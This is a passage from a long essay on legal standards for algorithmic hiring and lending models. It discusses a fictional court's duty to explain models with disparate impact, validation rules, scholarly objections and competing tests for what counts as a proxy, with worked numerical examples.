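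The rule also gives employers a reason to investigate their models. An employer that finds its model is using addresses to identify species can remove the addresses. Even an investigation that fails to produce a convincing explanation may lead to a better model. The court makes the employer's knowledge irrelevant because, if liability depended on it, an employer with a model that seemed to work would be safer not investigating.

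The ZPD objects that its personnel records are private and that its vendors' technology is a trade secret. The court does not order it to publish anything. But if the department will not let anyone examine a model that has a disparate impact, it may not rely on the model's accuracy as a defence.

The court adds that people should be able to understand decisions that affect them, and that the burden applies only if an employer has delegated selection to an algorithmically derived model and the results are discriminatory on their face. An employer with a traditional test can ask the people who designed it to explain it. The Home Office's consultants in *Essop* could not say why minority candidates failed more often, but the court's point is about why a test should identify good employees. Designers normally have some idea of what their questions measure, even if they cannot explain the gap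 in pass rates.

### An "understandable relationship"

The court took its standard partly from OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a guidance document on models that predict whether borrowers will repay. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, regulates America's national banks. Under the guidance, it would treat a variable as justified by business necessity if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". A borrower's record of missed payments would easily meet both conditions. The phase of the moon on the day of the application would fail the second, however well it predicted repayment.

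The Zootopia court endorses the phrase and concludes that it will not accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity. This goes further than the guidance. The OCC described variables that needed no further scrutiny but did not say that all others were unlawful, so a variable without an understandable relationship might have passed further scrutiny. The guidance also dealt with one variable at a time, whereas the ZPD's model uses thousands of details that may reveal an applicant's species only in combination.

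The guidance also gives the essay mixed support in other respects. The OCC told banks to understand their scoring models thoroughly and warned them against grouping customers by factors, such as having Spanish as a first language, that are so closely linked to a protected characteristic that they might serve as proxies for it. But where a bank decided by score alone, the OCC considered applicants with different scores not similarly situated, so their different results involved no disparate treatment. By that reasoning, Bert's higher score would prevent Charles from claiming disparate treatment.

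The regulator withdrew the guidance in April 2026. The replacement guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), discusses how banks should validate their models but sets no enforceable standards.

The essay also considers the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies to disclose the main factors that lowered a person's credit score, in order of importance. That rule helps an applicant understand her own result, but it does not require the factors to be relevant, so a lender that relied on the phase of the moon could comply by disclosing it.

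### Three ways to validate a test

American employers have traditionally defended their tests by validating them, which means showing that the results are related to the job. In 1978 four federal bodies jointly adopted the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which are also the source of the four-fifths rule. They recognise three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion-related validity* rests on data showing that results predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. For example, an employer might compare trainees' test marks with their later ratings.
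- *Content validity* requires a test to be a representative sample of the job itself, such as asking applicants for a typist's post to type a letter.
- *Construct validity* requires a test to measure an identifiable characteristic that matters for the job. An employer might show that a questionnaire measures patience, and that patient people are better at handling complaints.

The ZPD has only criterion-related evidence, but an employer may rely on any of the three kinds, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008). Under the Guidelines, a test generally counts as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.45 would reach that level with only 20 officers, five like each of the four in the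 table, so a model that only detected species could pass.

The Zootopia court rejects purely statistical validation for this reason. It accepts content validity because an applicant who does a task well in a test can be expected to do the same task well at work, whatever the applicant's species. It accepts construct validity because the test measures a characteristic that explains the connection between the applicant's details and the job. If the ZPD could show that its model measures motivation, and that motivated officers make more arrests, it would have evidence of construct validity.

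The Code of Federal Regulations describes construct validation as "both an extensive and arduous effort", involving a series of studies that include criterion-related ones. An employer would therefore need data to support a plausible story about songs. One of the main objections to the court's rule is that employers may be unable to produce such evidence for complex models.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. The plan would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

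### Disparate treatment in two steps

The court requires more than correlation because of how the law treats open discrimination. If the ZPD had noticed that carnivores have a higher average index and hired only carnivores, that would plainly be disparate treatment, and the fact that species predicts performance would be no defence. Title VII forbids employers to judge individuals by statistics about their race or, in Zootopia, their species.

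An employer that works out applicants' species from their addresses and then hires by species does the same thing "only in two steps rather than one". The court extends this reasoning to the ZPD. If the department's model selects applicants purely by species, the department effectively engages in disparate treatment, whether or not it realises how the model works.

This is a bold claim, since American disparate treatment normally requires discriminatory intent, and both lower courts had rejected the League's claim of disparate treatment. The dissenting judge relied on the ZPD's knowledge of the bias, which at least bears on intent, but the Supreme Court does not require even knowledge. The Court does not find the ZPD liable for disparate treatment, but uses the idea to decide what an employer must show to defend against a disparate impact claim. An employer that openly hired by species could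 not defend itself by pointing to a correlation between species and performance, so an employer whose model may be doing the same covertly must first show that the model's correlation with performance does not depend on species alone.

The argument is strongest for a model like the one in the sample, whose scores reveal only species. Most real proxies also carry some relevant information, and lawyers disagree about when such an input should legally count as a proxy.

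### Comparison with *Essop*

The Zootopia court requires an explanation and the UK Supreme Court in *Essop* did not, but the rulings are compatible because they concern different explanations at different stages of a claim. Like the claimants in *Essop*, the League does not have to explain why its group does worse. It shows that the ZPD's hires went from representative to almost exclusively carnivores when the department adopted the model, which is enough to require an answer. The ZPD must then explain why the model predicts performance.

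The ZPD could succeed without explaining the disadvantage. Suppose it proved that the model mostly measures running speed and that faster officers catch more suspects. It would then have explained the prediction, even if nobody knew whether herbivores in Zootopia run more slowly because of their bodies, their diet or a lack of running tracks in their neighbourhoods. If a historian proved that decades of discrimination had held back herbivores' careers, that would not help the ZPD.

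The two courts also had similar reasons, since both were unwilling to let an employer keep using a test unchallenged just because its opponents could not explain its effects. Under *Essop*, a claim can continue even if nobody can explain the disadvantage, but the employer can still win by justifying the test. The ZPD, however, loses its defence if nobody can explain the prediction. A British court that adopted both rules would hold an employer liable for using a model that put a group at a disadvantage if nobody could explain either the disadvantage or the prediction.

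*Essop* does not require British courts to take that second step, because the parties settled before any tribunal ruled on justification. The Home Office also lacked the correlation that the ZPD could prove. In *Dean*, the earlier case about the same test, the Home Office's justification failed because the test did not match the job, which an American lawyer would call a lack of content validity. The Home Office seems to have had no statistical evidence like the ZPD's to weigh against that mismatch, so *Dean* does not show what a tribunal would do with a model that predicts performance for unknown reasons.

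The American government has moved away from both rules. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Justice Department gave the EEOC that June, concludes that business necessity requires only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. The ZPD's correlation would easily meet that standard. The opinion also presumes that selection procedures are job-related and considers the EEOC's current rules on validation studies unlawful.

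Plaintiffs must also prove more under the opinion than under *Essop*. They must show that the employer's practice itself caused the disparity, not "external factors or other employer practices". *Essop* does not require claimants to separate the effect of a rule from that of a context factor. If American courts followed the Office of Legal Counsel, the League might have to show that the disparity did not come from something outside the model, such as the effects of past discrimination on the officers' performance. That would be hard to do without explaining the disadvantage.

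## Objections to making the employer explain the model

In Grimmelmann and Westreich's essay, a fictional court holds that an employer whose model has a disparate impact must explain why the model predicts job performance. Grimmelmann and Westreich could write their own precedent, but a real American court would start from Title VII and from federal guidelines that let an employer validate a test by statistics alone. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work had prompted the essay, published a direct reply in 2018. The other objections mostly come from scholars writing about causal explanation or algorithmic hiring in general.

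### Does a correlation already satisfy the law?

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" data mining of this kind. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already explained the reasoning to the EEOC. A court first asks whether the trait the employer seeks matters to the job. If it does, the court asks whether the model predicts that trait accurately enough. Courts disagree about how strict to be, but a predictive test need not be perfect. The police department in the essay (the ZPD) would probably pass, because nobody disputes its measure of performance or the correlation.

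The testimony divides discriminatory models into those "not good enough" and those "too good". Current law can in theory deal with a model that predicts badly because its data are faulty, but it has more trouble with an accurate model that picks up a real inequality. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It left distance out because residential segregation can tie distance to race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst thought such a model might well be valid under the guidelines.

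American courts use the phrase "manifest relationship" for the link between a test and a job. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a later reply to the essay, adds that a model as a whole can have such a relationship to performance even if none of its inputs does. On that view, the ZPD would not have to connect an applicant's favourite Gazelle song with police work.

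Pauline Kim, a law professor, disagrees. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), she argues that if a correlation were enough, job-relatedness would be a tautology, since data mining selects inputs for their correlation with the outcome. This overstates the point a little, because a model can fit old records and still fail with new applicants. But a legal test that rules out only models that do not work offers no protection against a model that works by detecting race. Kim also thinks the guidelines are a poor fit for data-mined models, because they were written for ability tests and a data-mined model instead identifies behaviour that correlates with success.

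Statistical significance is a particularly weak safeguard when an employer has a lot of data. With records on 100,000 employees, a correlation of 0.007 would be significant at the guidelines' 0.05 level but would explain only about 0.005 per cent of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* therefore proposes replacing significance tests with flexible tests of reasonableness, and judging a model's validity by whether it rests on the important functions of the job.

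Barocas and Selbst's reading is the more natural description of American law, and Grimmelmann and Westreich are better understood as proposing a change. That change would not overturn a considered rule, however, because, as Jotwell's reviewer remarked, the lack of an explanation was not especially relevant until data mining raised the question.

### Plausible stories

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two ways a model can be hard to explain. An inscrutable model reaches its results in a way nobody can follow. A nonintuitive model makes no sense to anyone, even if its rules are perfectly clear. For example, a model might have the clear but strange rule "Add 1.8 points if the applicant's favourite song is 'Try Everything'".

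People usually rely on intuition to judge whether a rule is sound, and sometimes this works. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on pneumonia patients' records associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients noticed their symptoms sooner and hospitals treated them faster. Anyone who knows about asthma can see that concluding these patients need less care would be dangerous. But Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on a history of skin cancer, even an expert might not be able to tell whether the rule was sound.

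People can also find a false explanation intuitive. In another case, researchers found that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The obvious explanation is that people photograph wolves in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the opposite explanation would have been just as convincing. Employers can also explain opposite findings about workers. One company found that people who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, and its chief analytics officer suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices. If they had left sooner, he could have said that people who dislike default settings are restless.

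Selbst and Barocas object that Grimmelmann and Westreich treat the ability to tell a story about a model as a sign that it is legitimate. If nobody can connect the song with police work, the fictional court presumes that the model is detecting species. But the song might reflect some unknown characteristic unrelated to species, and the ZPD would then lose a sound model because nobody could think of the explanation.

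The reply is that the fictional court wants more than a plausible explanation. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* refers to "empirically validated evidence", which can sometimes help distinguish between explanations. In the essay's sample, carnivores score 50 points more than herbivores on average. Suppose that there are equal numbers of each, that 51.8 per cent of carnivores and 48.2 per cent of herbivores prefer "Try Everything", and that this preference has no other connection with performance. The song's fans will then average 125.9 points and everyone else 124.1, a difference of exactly 1.8. Within each group, however, fans will do no better than others. If the preference instead reflects motivation, fans should do better within each group.

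The ZPD could make this comparison without any theory of music. It would need to know its officers' species, which Clawhauser deleted from the data. Kim argues that employers should keep such records for this reason. The comparison could support the use of a strange but legitimate input, or discredit a plausible story. It would not be conclusive about the whole model, because scores can predict performance within each group and still depend mostly on species. But it is better evidence than a story about exercise, and the fictional court is wrong to be so wary of statistics.

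Selbst and Barocas also suggest a technical fix, which is to give the model a richer set of inputs. This should remove the problem, because a model will rely on group membership only if membership accounts for more of the variation in performance than the available inputs do. But inputs that rich may be hard to get. The ZPD had thousands of details about each employee, and its scores still matched species perfectly in the sample.

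Their main alternative is to make developers document a model's target variable, its data, the options they rejected and how people use the results. An employer could publish this record as an impact statement or disclose it in a lawsuit. Such records would often expose careless work, but they would not resolve the ZPD's case. The trial court had already examined the target variable, the data and the cut-off and found no fault with them, and nobody knew whether the model was detecting species.

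### Which causes count as racial?

To apply the essay's test, a court has to separate the protected characteristic from the "non-discriminatory" variables that might explain a prediction. The philosopher Lily Hu doubts that anyone can do this neutrally. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2022), she argues that approaches which identify the causal effects of race and then sort them "fail to get off the ground" because they first need an account of what race is.

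Hu developed part of this argument in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), using an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent employers made-up résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding ones. Hu observes that nobody runs the same experiment comparing Katies with Claires. The names in the original experiment matter because of the history and social practices attached to being black or white in America. If such practices are part of what race is, then schooling and neighbourhood may be part of it too, in which case a researcher cannot hold them fixed and change only race, as people usually say this experiment did.

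People can agree on every fact in an employer's explanation and still disagree about whether it shows that the model does not discriminate by race, because they have different views of what race is. Suppose a police force's model gives lower scores to applicants who live far away, and the force proves that long commutes make officers quit. This is a good causal explanation, and it does not mention race. Suppose also that black applicants live farther away because of segregation. Someone who thinks of race as ancestry or appearance will say that the model scores applicants by distance. Someone who thinks that living under segregation is part of what it means to be black in that city may say that it scores them by race.

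Alice Xiang, a researcher on AI ethics, is more optimistic about causal methods. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), she notes that American statutes already define discrimination as treatment "because of" a protected characteristic. She argues that causal methods could let developers use data on race to counteract its effects, and could help courts distinguish this from using race to make disparities worse. This is a good reason to want causal analysis, but it does not settle what should count as part of race.

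Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer Hu more directly. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One can say that it pecks at an object because the object is crimson, or because it is red. The second description is more abstract, and both can be true. A function τ, which they call an alignment, links the two levels by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The abstract description is a good one if, for every change *x* in the shade,

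τ(result of making change *x*) = result of making change τ(*x*).

Changing crimson to cyan and then describing the result in broad terms must give the same answer as changing red to blue.

Mossé and colleagues treat race as the abstract level and its natural and social constituents as the detailed one. On their account, race causes worse treatment if changing race by changing some of those constituents changes the treatment. Changing race always requires changing some of its constituents, but this is no more of a problem than having to change something's shade to turn it from red to blue. A court using this account could state openly whether it counts a segregated address as a constituent of race.

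The court would still have to choose what goes on the list, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this requires moral judgement. Hu's argument therefore undermines the hope that a causal explanation will settle the matter neutrally, though it does not make such an explanation impossible. An ordinary disparate impact claim largely avoids the difficulty, because the claimant only has to show what a practice does to her group. In *Naeem*, Lady Hale similarly refused to ask whether a late start was peculiar to Muslim chaplains. Grimmelmann and Westreich bring the question back at the defence stage, because they borrow their reasoning from disparate treatment.

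### What interpretability methods can show

With methods such as SHAP, the ZPD could learn that addresses have a large weight in its model, but not whether they matter because they reveal species. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can go further, partly with the mathematics of causal abstraction. They propose that certain internal values represent a concept, then change those values and check whether the output changes as predicted.

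Suppose an analyst found values inside the ZPD's model that differed between herbivores and carnivores. She could give Charles, a herbivore, the values typical of carnivores and leave everything else unchanged. If his score rose from 100 to 150, that would be strong evidence that the model was inferring species and using it. A failure to find such values would prove much less, because a model can sort applicants by species without keeping a separate internal record of species. The model that uses only home addresses does this with a list of districts.

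The fictional court wants to know whether the song predicts performance because of motivation or because of species. Even a complete account of the model would not show this, since the model has no data on either. The ZPD would have to study its officers to find out. The interpretability methods of 2025 and 2026 can therefore help an employer identify which inputs to investigate, and may help a claimant show that a model relies on a protected characteristic, but they cannot by themselves meet the duty to explain.

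Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold". They distinguish it from interpretable AI, meaning models whose workings people can follow directly. They acknowledge that an interpretable model may be less accurate, but think it is better to face that trade-off openly.

### Accuracy and the human alternative

The law professor Michael Selmi thinks critics of algorithms tend to forget the human decisions that algorithms replace. In *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (Selmi, 2021), he argues that algorithms probably discriminate less than people do, and that disparate impact law can deal with the ones that discriminate, including black boxes. Research has repeatedly found that unstructured job interviews do not predict performance and can make assessments less accurate. Interviewers tend to favour people like themselves,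 and referrals from existing staff often exclude minorities. Selmi also cites a study in which online mortgage lenders discriminated less than traditional ones, and studies in which judges did worse than algorithms in bail or sentencing decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) also responds to calls for new regulation by pointing to current discrimination law.

Lending and bail differ from hiring because records show whether a borrower repaid or a defendant came to court, whereas a performance rating is often a manager's opinion. A hiring model trained on such ratings may therefore reproduce the prejudice it is supposed to replace. The comparison with human judgement also weakens the ZPD's case, because the ZPD hired a representative mix of animals until it adopted its model.

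In other cases Selmi's comparison favours the model. The British insurer's recruiters, for example, used to put 200 women on a shortlist of 640. Its model shortlisted 240, and the share of trainees with good ratings rose from 55 to 70 per cent. If a duty to explain sent the insurer back to its recruiters, women would lose 40 interviews and the insurer would get worse trainees. If the insurer could instead buy an interpretable model that shortlisted 240 women, and 67 per cent of the resulting trainees got good ratings, it would have three fewer good trainees in every hundred. How much women and employers would lose under the duty therefore depends on what employers would use instead.

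The fictional court limits its rule to algorithmic models because an employer can ask the designers of a traditional procedure to explain it. That is reasonable for a written test, but a recruiter's hunch has no designer, and the recruiter may not know where it came from. If employers have to explain only the model, they have a reason to prefer the hunch. A fairer rule would require comparable evidence for both.

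Kim's proposal treats opaque models as strictly as the essay's does, but it gives employers another way to avoid liability. Title VII forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex, and Kim reads this as possibly banning biased classification in its own right. The employer would have to prove that its model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful". It would first show that errors or unrepresentative data had not distorted the results. People could then debate whether the inputs were acceptable grounds for a decision. If the model is uninterpretable, nobody can have that debate, and a correlation would not be enough to defend the model.

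Kim would, however, excuse a biased model if the selection process as a whole did not disadvantage the group. The US Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line defense" by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The employer used an exam that black employees failed disproportionately often, but it promoted 22.9 per cent of the black employees who took it and 13.5 per cent of the white ones. Kim thinks the defence would encourage employers to check their algorithms and correct the overall result. The *Teal* majority's concern for individuals remains a difficulty, because if the ZPD wrongly rejects Charles, he gains nothing when it hires a different herbivore.

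### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A claimant may not need an explanation if she can show that another model would serve the employer equally well and harm her group less. In the essay, the League lost in the Court of Appeals because it could not produce such a model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) would require the employer to look for one before using its own.

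They rely on model multiplicity, which means that equally good models can make their mistakes about different people, so one may reject far more women than another. Two models count as equally good if their performance on the same test data differs by less than some small amount ε. Suppose the ZPD counts an officer as a success if he or she reaches an index of 130. Its model hires Bert, who falls short, and Denise, who succeeds. It correctly rejects Amy and wrongly rejects Charles, so it is right about two of the four officers. A model that hired Amy and Denise would also be right about two, but it would choose one officer from each group.

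The example also shows how much the comparison between the models depends on the measure of performance. Bert and Denise have an average index of 150, but Amy and Denise average 125. The ZPD built its own model to predict the index, so it would have a good argument that the second model is worse.

Developers already try different inputs, settings and ways of handling missing data to find the most accurate model. Black and colleagues want them to record the disparity each version produces and choose the least discriminatory of those that perform about equally well. An independent monitor who examined the lender Upstart ran a similar search and found models that had less disparate impact and performed comparably, though the monitor did not explore every option. Claimants usually lack the data and money for such a search. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that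 a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory models while developing their algorithms.

American law is usually understood to require the claimant to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but Black and colleagues find support for putting at least part of the burden on the employer. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a federal appeals court held that business necessity meant having no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the worker's task, but it did not expressly reject the earlier approach. The 1978 guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of an employer's validation study. In 1991 Congress avoided defining the standard and referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a decision that made such claims harder.

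Black and colleagues say that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, but do not promise a large improvement. If a model already makes few mistakes, developers have little room to redistribute them. Developers also cannot know in advance which changes will help most, and a long search may cost more than they are willing to pay.

Multiplicity also gives a developer room to choose only while a model is less accurate than its inputs allow, which matters particularly for the essay's home-address model. Suppose that addresses reveal an applicant's species and nothing else relevant to police work. The best prediction from an address is then the average for the species group, and the home-address model already makes it. Any version that used the same addresses to choose more herbivores would lower the expected performance of the officers hired. The ZPD could search diligently, find no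 equally good alternative, and keep a model that only detects species. A claimant could propose different inputs, such as a running test, but the ZPD might object to the cost. If it did, only a demand to know why addresses predict performance would expose what was wrong with the model.

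## Support groups and postcodes: tests for what counts as a proxy

Most inputs that correlate with a protected characteristic also carry some relevant information of their own, unlike the home addresses in Grimmelmann and Westreich's essay, so it is not obvious which of them to call proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds no agreed definition of a proxy among programmers and no consistent one among American judges. Courts have called location and ancestry proxies for race but have declined to call certain hairstyles proxies, even though they are closely associated with race.

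Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, compares the main definitions using two hypothetical models.

- A life insurer's model predicts which customers will make a claim. The law in this example forbids the insurer to use genetic information, so the model has no genetic test results. But it does know who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease, and it uses that. (Real American federal law restricts health insurers and employers in this way, while the rules for life insurers vary from state to state.)
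- A bank's model predicts which applicants will repay a loan. It has never had any data on race. It uses postcodes, and it turns down a disproportionate number of black and Latino applicants.

The tests that scholars and courts have proposed give conflicting results on whether the support group is a proxy for genes and whether the postcode is a proxy for race, though many people would say that both are.

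### Predicting through the protected characteristic

Prince and Schwarcz, who devised the original insurance example, treat proxy discrimination as a special kind of disparate impact. They count a practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from that harm. Researchers can check this by controlling for the protected characteristic. If they had the customers' genetic test results, they could compare only people with the same genetic risk. Members of the support group would probably be no more likely to claim than anyone else, which would show that membership had predicted claims only because of its link with genes.

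In the original version, the Facebook group campaigned for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Charging its members more would probably harm African Americans disproportionately. Prince and Schwarcz still think that membership would not be a proxy for race, because members would be more likely to claim by the same margin even when compared only with people of the same race. They assume that factors such as income and access to health care explain any difference in life expectancy between the races. An input can therefore be a proxy for one protected characteristic and also harm people who share another, without being a proxy for the second.

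Hellman objects that the test gives the wrong answer for the bank. Postcodes correlate with wealth and income as well as with race, so they would still help to predict repayment among applicants of the same race. But this rules out the postcode as a proxy only if a proxy must predict *solely* through the protected characteristic. Hellman reads the test that way, and Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition with that stricter wording. Under the looser wording, "at least in part", the postcode would be a proxy if race helped to predict repayment in some way that the bank's permitted data did not capture more directly.

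Sharma instead objects that the same input can be a proxy in one model and not in another. Membership of the support group might stand in for genes when a model predicts insurance claims, but not when it predicts how quickly customers answer emails. This seems more like a strength in a legal test, since a court has to judge a particular use of a particular model.

The check needs only statistics, but they must include data on the protected characteristic, which the insurer may not have. It partly explains the prediction by showing how much of it depends on genes, but it does not explain why people with the mutation join support groups.

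### A history of discrimination

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who named this question the "hard proxy problem", proposes a test based on history instead. As Hellman quotes her, an input is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a "causal-explanatory chain" that began with discrimination against the protected group. The bank's postcodes probably meet this test, because past discrimination helped to determine where black and Latino families live. The support group probably does not, because people with a genetic disease would find comfort in each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

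This test requires something close to an explanation of the disadvantage. The claimants in *Essop* could not have met it, because nobody knew why minority candidates failed more often.

On Johnson's view, an input can be a proxy for a protected characteristic even if the two are not correlated now. Suppose a city once forced its black residents into one district and denied the district investment, but the racial mix is now the same in every district. A bank that avoids the district because houses there are still worth less might be using a proxy for race, even though it turns down black and white applicants at the same rate. A claim of indirect discrimination by race would fail, because the practice no longer puts black applicants at a particular disadvantage.

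### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs. Feeney, who was not a veteran, had passed several examinations for better jobs during her 12 years as a state employee. Each time, the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores. According to Hellman, 97.7 per cent of veterans at the time were men.

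The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the legislature could foresee the harm to women, but held that this did not prove a discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose requires that the legislature "selected or reaffirmed" the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

Hellman concludes from this that an input is a proxy only if someone chose it because it correlates with the protected characteristic. By this test, neither of her two models uses a proxy, because nobody chose the support group to find people with the mutation, or the postcodes to find black applicants. Machine learning would involve almost no proxies, since a training procedure has no purposes of its own. The test fits the older American meaning of proxy discrimination, which *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes as intentional discrimination by people. The standard example is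 redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve areas with mostly black residents as a covert way of refusing black customers.

To apply the test, a court needs to know why people at the bank chose or kept the postcode as an input to the model. Internal emails may be better evidence of this than any analysis of the model.

### Measuring information in bits

Swisher wants to avoid arguing about individual inputs. The test that Swisher proposes applies to the model's output, and uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For an output *X* and a protected characteristic *Y*, it is

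I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of output and characteristic. The result is zero bits if the two are independent. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, it is one bit if the decision reveals a person's group with certainty.

Swisher suggests that the law might presume proxy discrimination above, say, 0.1 bits, or above 10 per cent of the information needed to identify the characteristic completely. Under his proposal, a company could exceed the limit only by showing that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists. The calculation requires only the model's decisions and each person's protected characteristic, with no explanation.

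However, the result for the support group is odd. Suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 customers have the mutation. The support group has 125 members, of whom 100 have it, and the insurer charges all 125 a higher premium and everyone else the standard one. A customer picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of having the mutation, but a customer who pays the higher premium has an 80 per cent chance. Yet the mutual information between premium and mutation is only 0.006 bits, because the standard premium reveals almost nothing about the other 99,875 customers.

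Even a model that identified everyone with the mutation would stay under the 0.1-bit ceiling, because fully identifying such a rare trait takes only 0.08 bits. The percentage ceiling is better suited to rare traits, but the model in this example would stay under that one too, at 7 per cent.

Sharma's own test is meant for situations like this. It looks for the value of an input that reveals most about a protected characteristic, instead of averaging over all customers. The strength of the evidence is the proportion of people with the mutation who belong to the support group, divided by the proportion of people without it who belong:

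(100 / 1,000) ÷ (25 / 99,000) = 396.

By this measure, membership is extremely revealing. Sharma lets each company decide how strong the evidence must be, and suggests comparing an input with ones that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. The figure measures only how well an input could act as a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* distinguishes this from whether the input is used as one, so a revealing input alone would not show discrimination.

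### Two districts

Hellman's bank example has no figures, so an invented example with figures can show how the tests apply. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, who live in districts X and Y. The lender knows where they live but not which group they belong to.

| Group | Applicants in X | Repayment rate in X | Applicants in Y | Repayment rate in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
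| A | 800 | 90% | 200 | 80% |
| B | 200 | 80% | 800 | 70% |

Overall, 88 per cent of the applicants in X would repay, compared with 72 per cent in Y. The lender's model detects this 16-point gap, and the lender lends only in X. It therefore approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Within each group, people in X repay only 10 points more often than people in Y. The other 6 points arise because group A, which repays 10 points more often in either district, makes up 80 per cent of the applicants in X but only 20 per cent in Y:

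16 = 10 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 10.

The district is thus partly a proxy for the group. Whether it counts as a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's test depends on the test's wording. If the district must predict repayment solely through group membership, it is not a proxy, because 10 points remain after accounting for the group. If it need only do so "at least in part", the 6 points due to group membership make it a proxy, unless permitted data such as income would capture those points more directly.

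Both wordings give poor results when the figures change slightly. Suppose the repayment rates in X and Y were 95 and 94 per cent for group A, and 70 and 69 per cent for group B. The gap between the districts would still be 16 points, and group membership would account for 15 of them, but the district would not count as a proxy under the strict version because of the remaining point. Now suppose that the original repayment rates applied, but group A made up 51 per cent of the applicants in X and 49 per cent in Y. Group membership would account for only 0.2 points of a 10.2-point gap, but the district would count as a proxy under the loose version. The fictional police model is easier to classify. It counts as a proxy under both versions, because its scores do not predict performance within a species group.

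The group could equally be called a partial proxy for the district, since group A's repayment rate is 16 percentage points higher than group B's overall but 10 points higher within each district. The difference is that the law restricts the use of group membership but not the use of district.

Johnson's test depends on why the groups live where they do, which the table does not show. If the city once banned group B from living in X, the district is probably a proxy. If group B arrived recently and settled in Y to be near a factory, the district is probably not a proxy, even though the figures in the table are the same. Real segregation often has several causes, and a court would then have to decide how much of it must result from past discrimination for the district to count as a proxy.

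Under *Feeney*, the lender has not used a proxy, because it chose district X for its repayment rate. This would still be true if a manager later learned how the loans were distributed between the groups and kept the rule because it was profitable. But if the manager kept it to avoid lending to group B, then even with every loan decision unchanged, the district would become a proxy.

Swisher calculates that the decisions of a hiring model with the same rates, 80 per cent for white applicants and 20 per cent for black applicants, contain 0.278 bits of information about group membership. The lender's decisions contain the same amount, almost three times his suggested ceiling, so the law would presume proxy discrimination. But the figure would be the same whether the district predicted nothing within either group or the whole 16-point gap remained within each. The calculation does not use repayment,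 so it cannot show why the district is useful to the lender.

The mutual information test really measures disparity, and its suggested ceiling is lenient. If the lender approved 68 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B, the mutual information would be 0.096 bits, just under the ceiling. Yet group B's approval rate would be 47 per cent of group A's, far below the four-fifths rule's 80 per cent benchmark. The British insurer's recruitment model, which shortlisted 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, would score only about 0.02 bits.

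It would be more natural to treat being a proxy as a matter of degree. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing the "proxy power" of the available models. In his example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power, so they were perfect proxies. Fagan would still let the bank use them unless it could predict default equally well from something unrelated to marital status.

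For the two districts, this would mean looking for another model. Suppose one based on applicants' records of paying rent predicted repayment equally well and approved 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The lender should then switch to it, whether or not the district counts as a proxy. The choice would be harder if the second model was slightly less accurate, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power for such cases. Somebody would still have to decide how much proxy power to allow, but the decision would no longer depend on whether a 16-point gap had disappeared completely.

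### What the word is for

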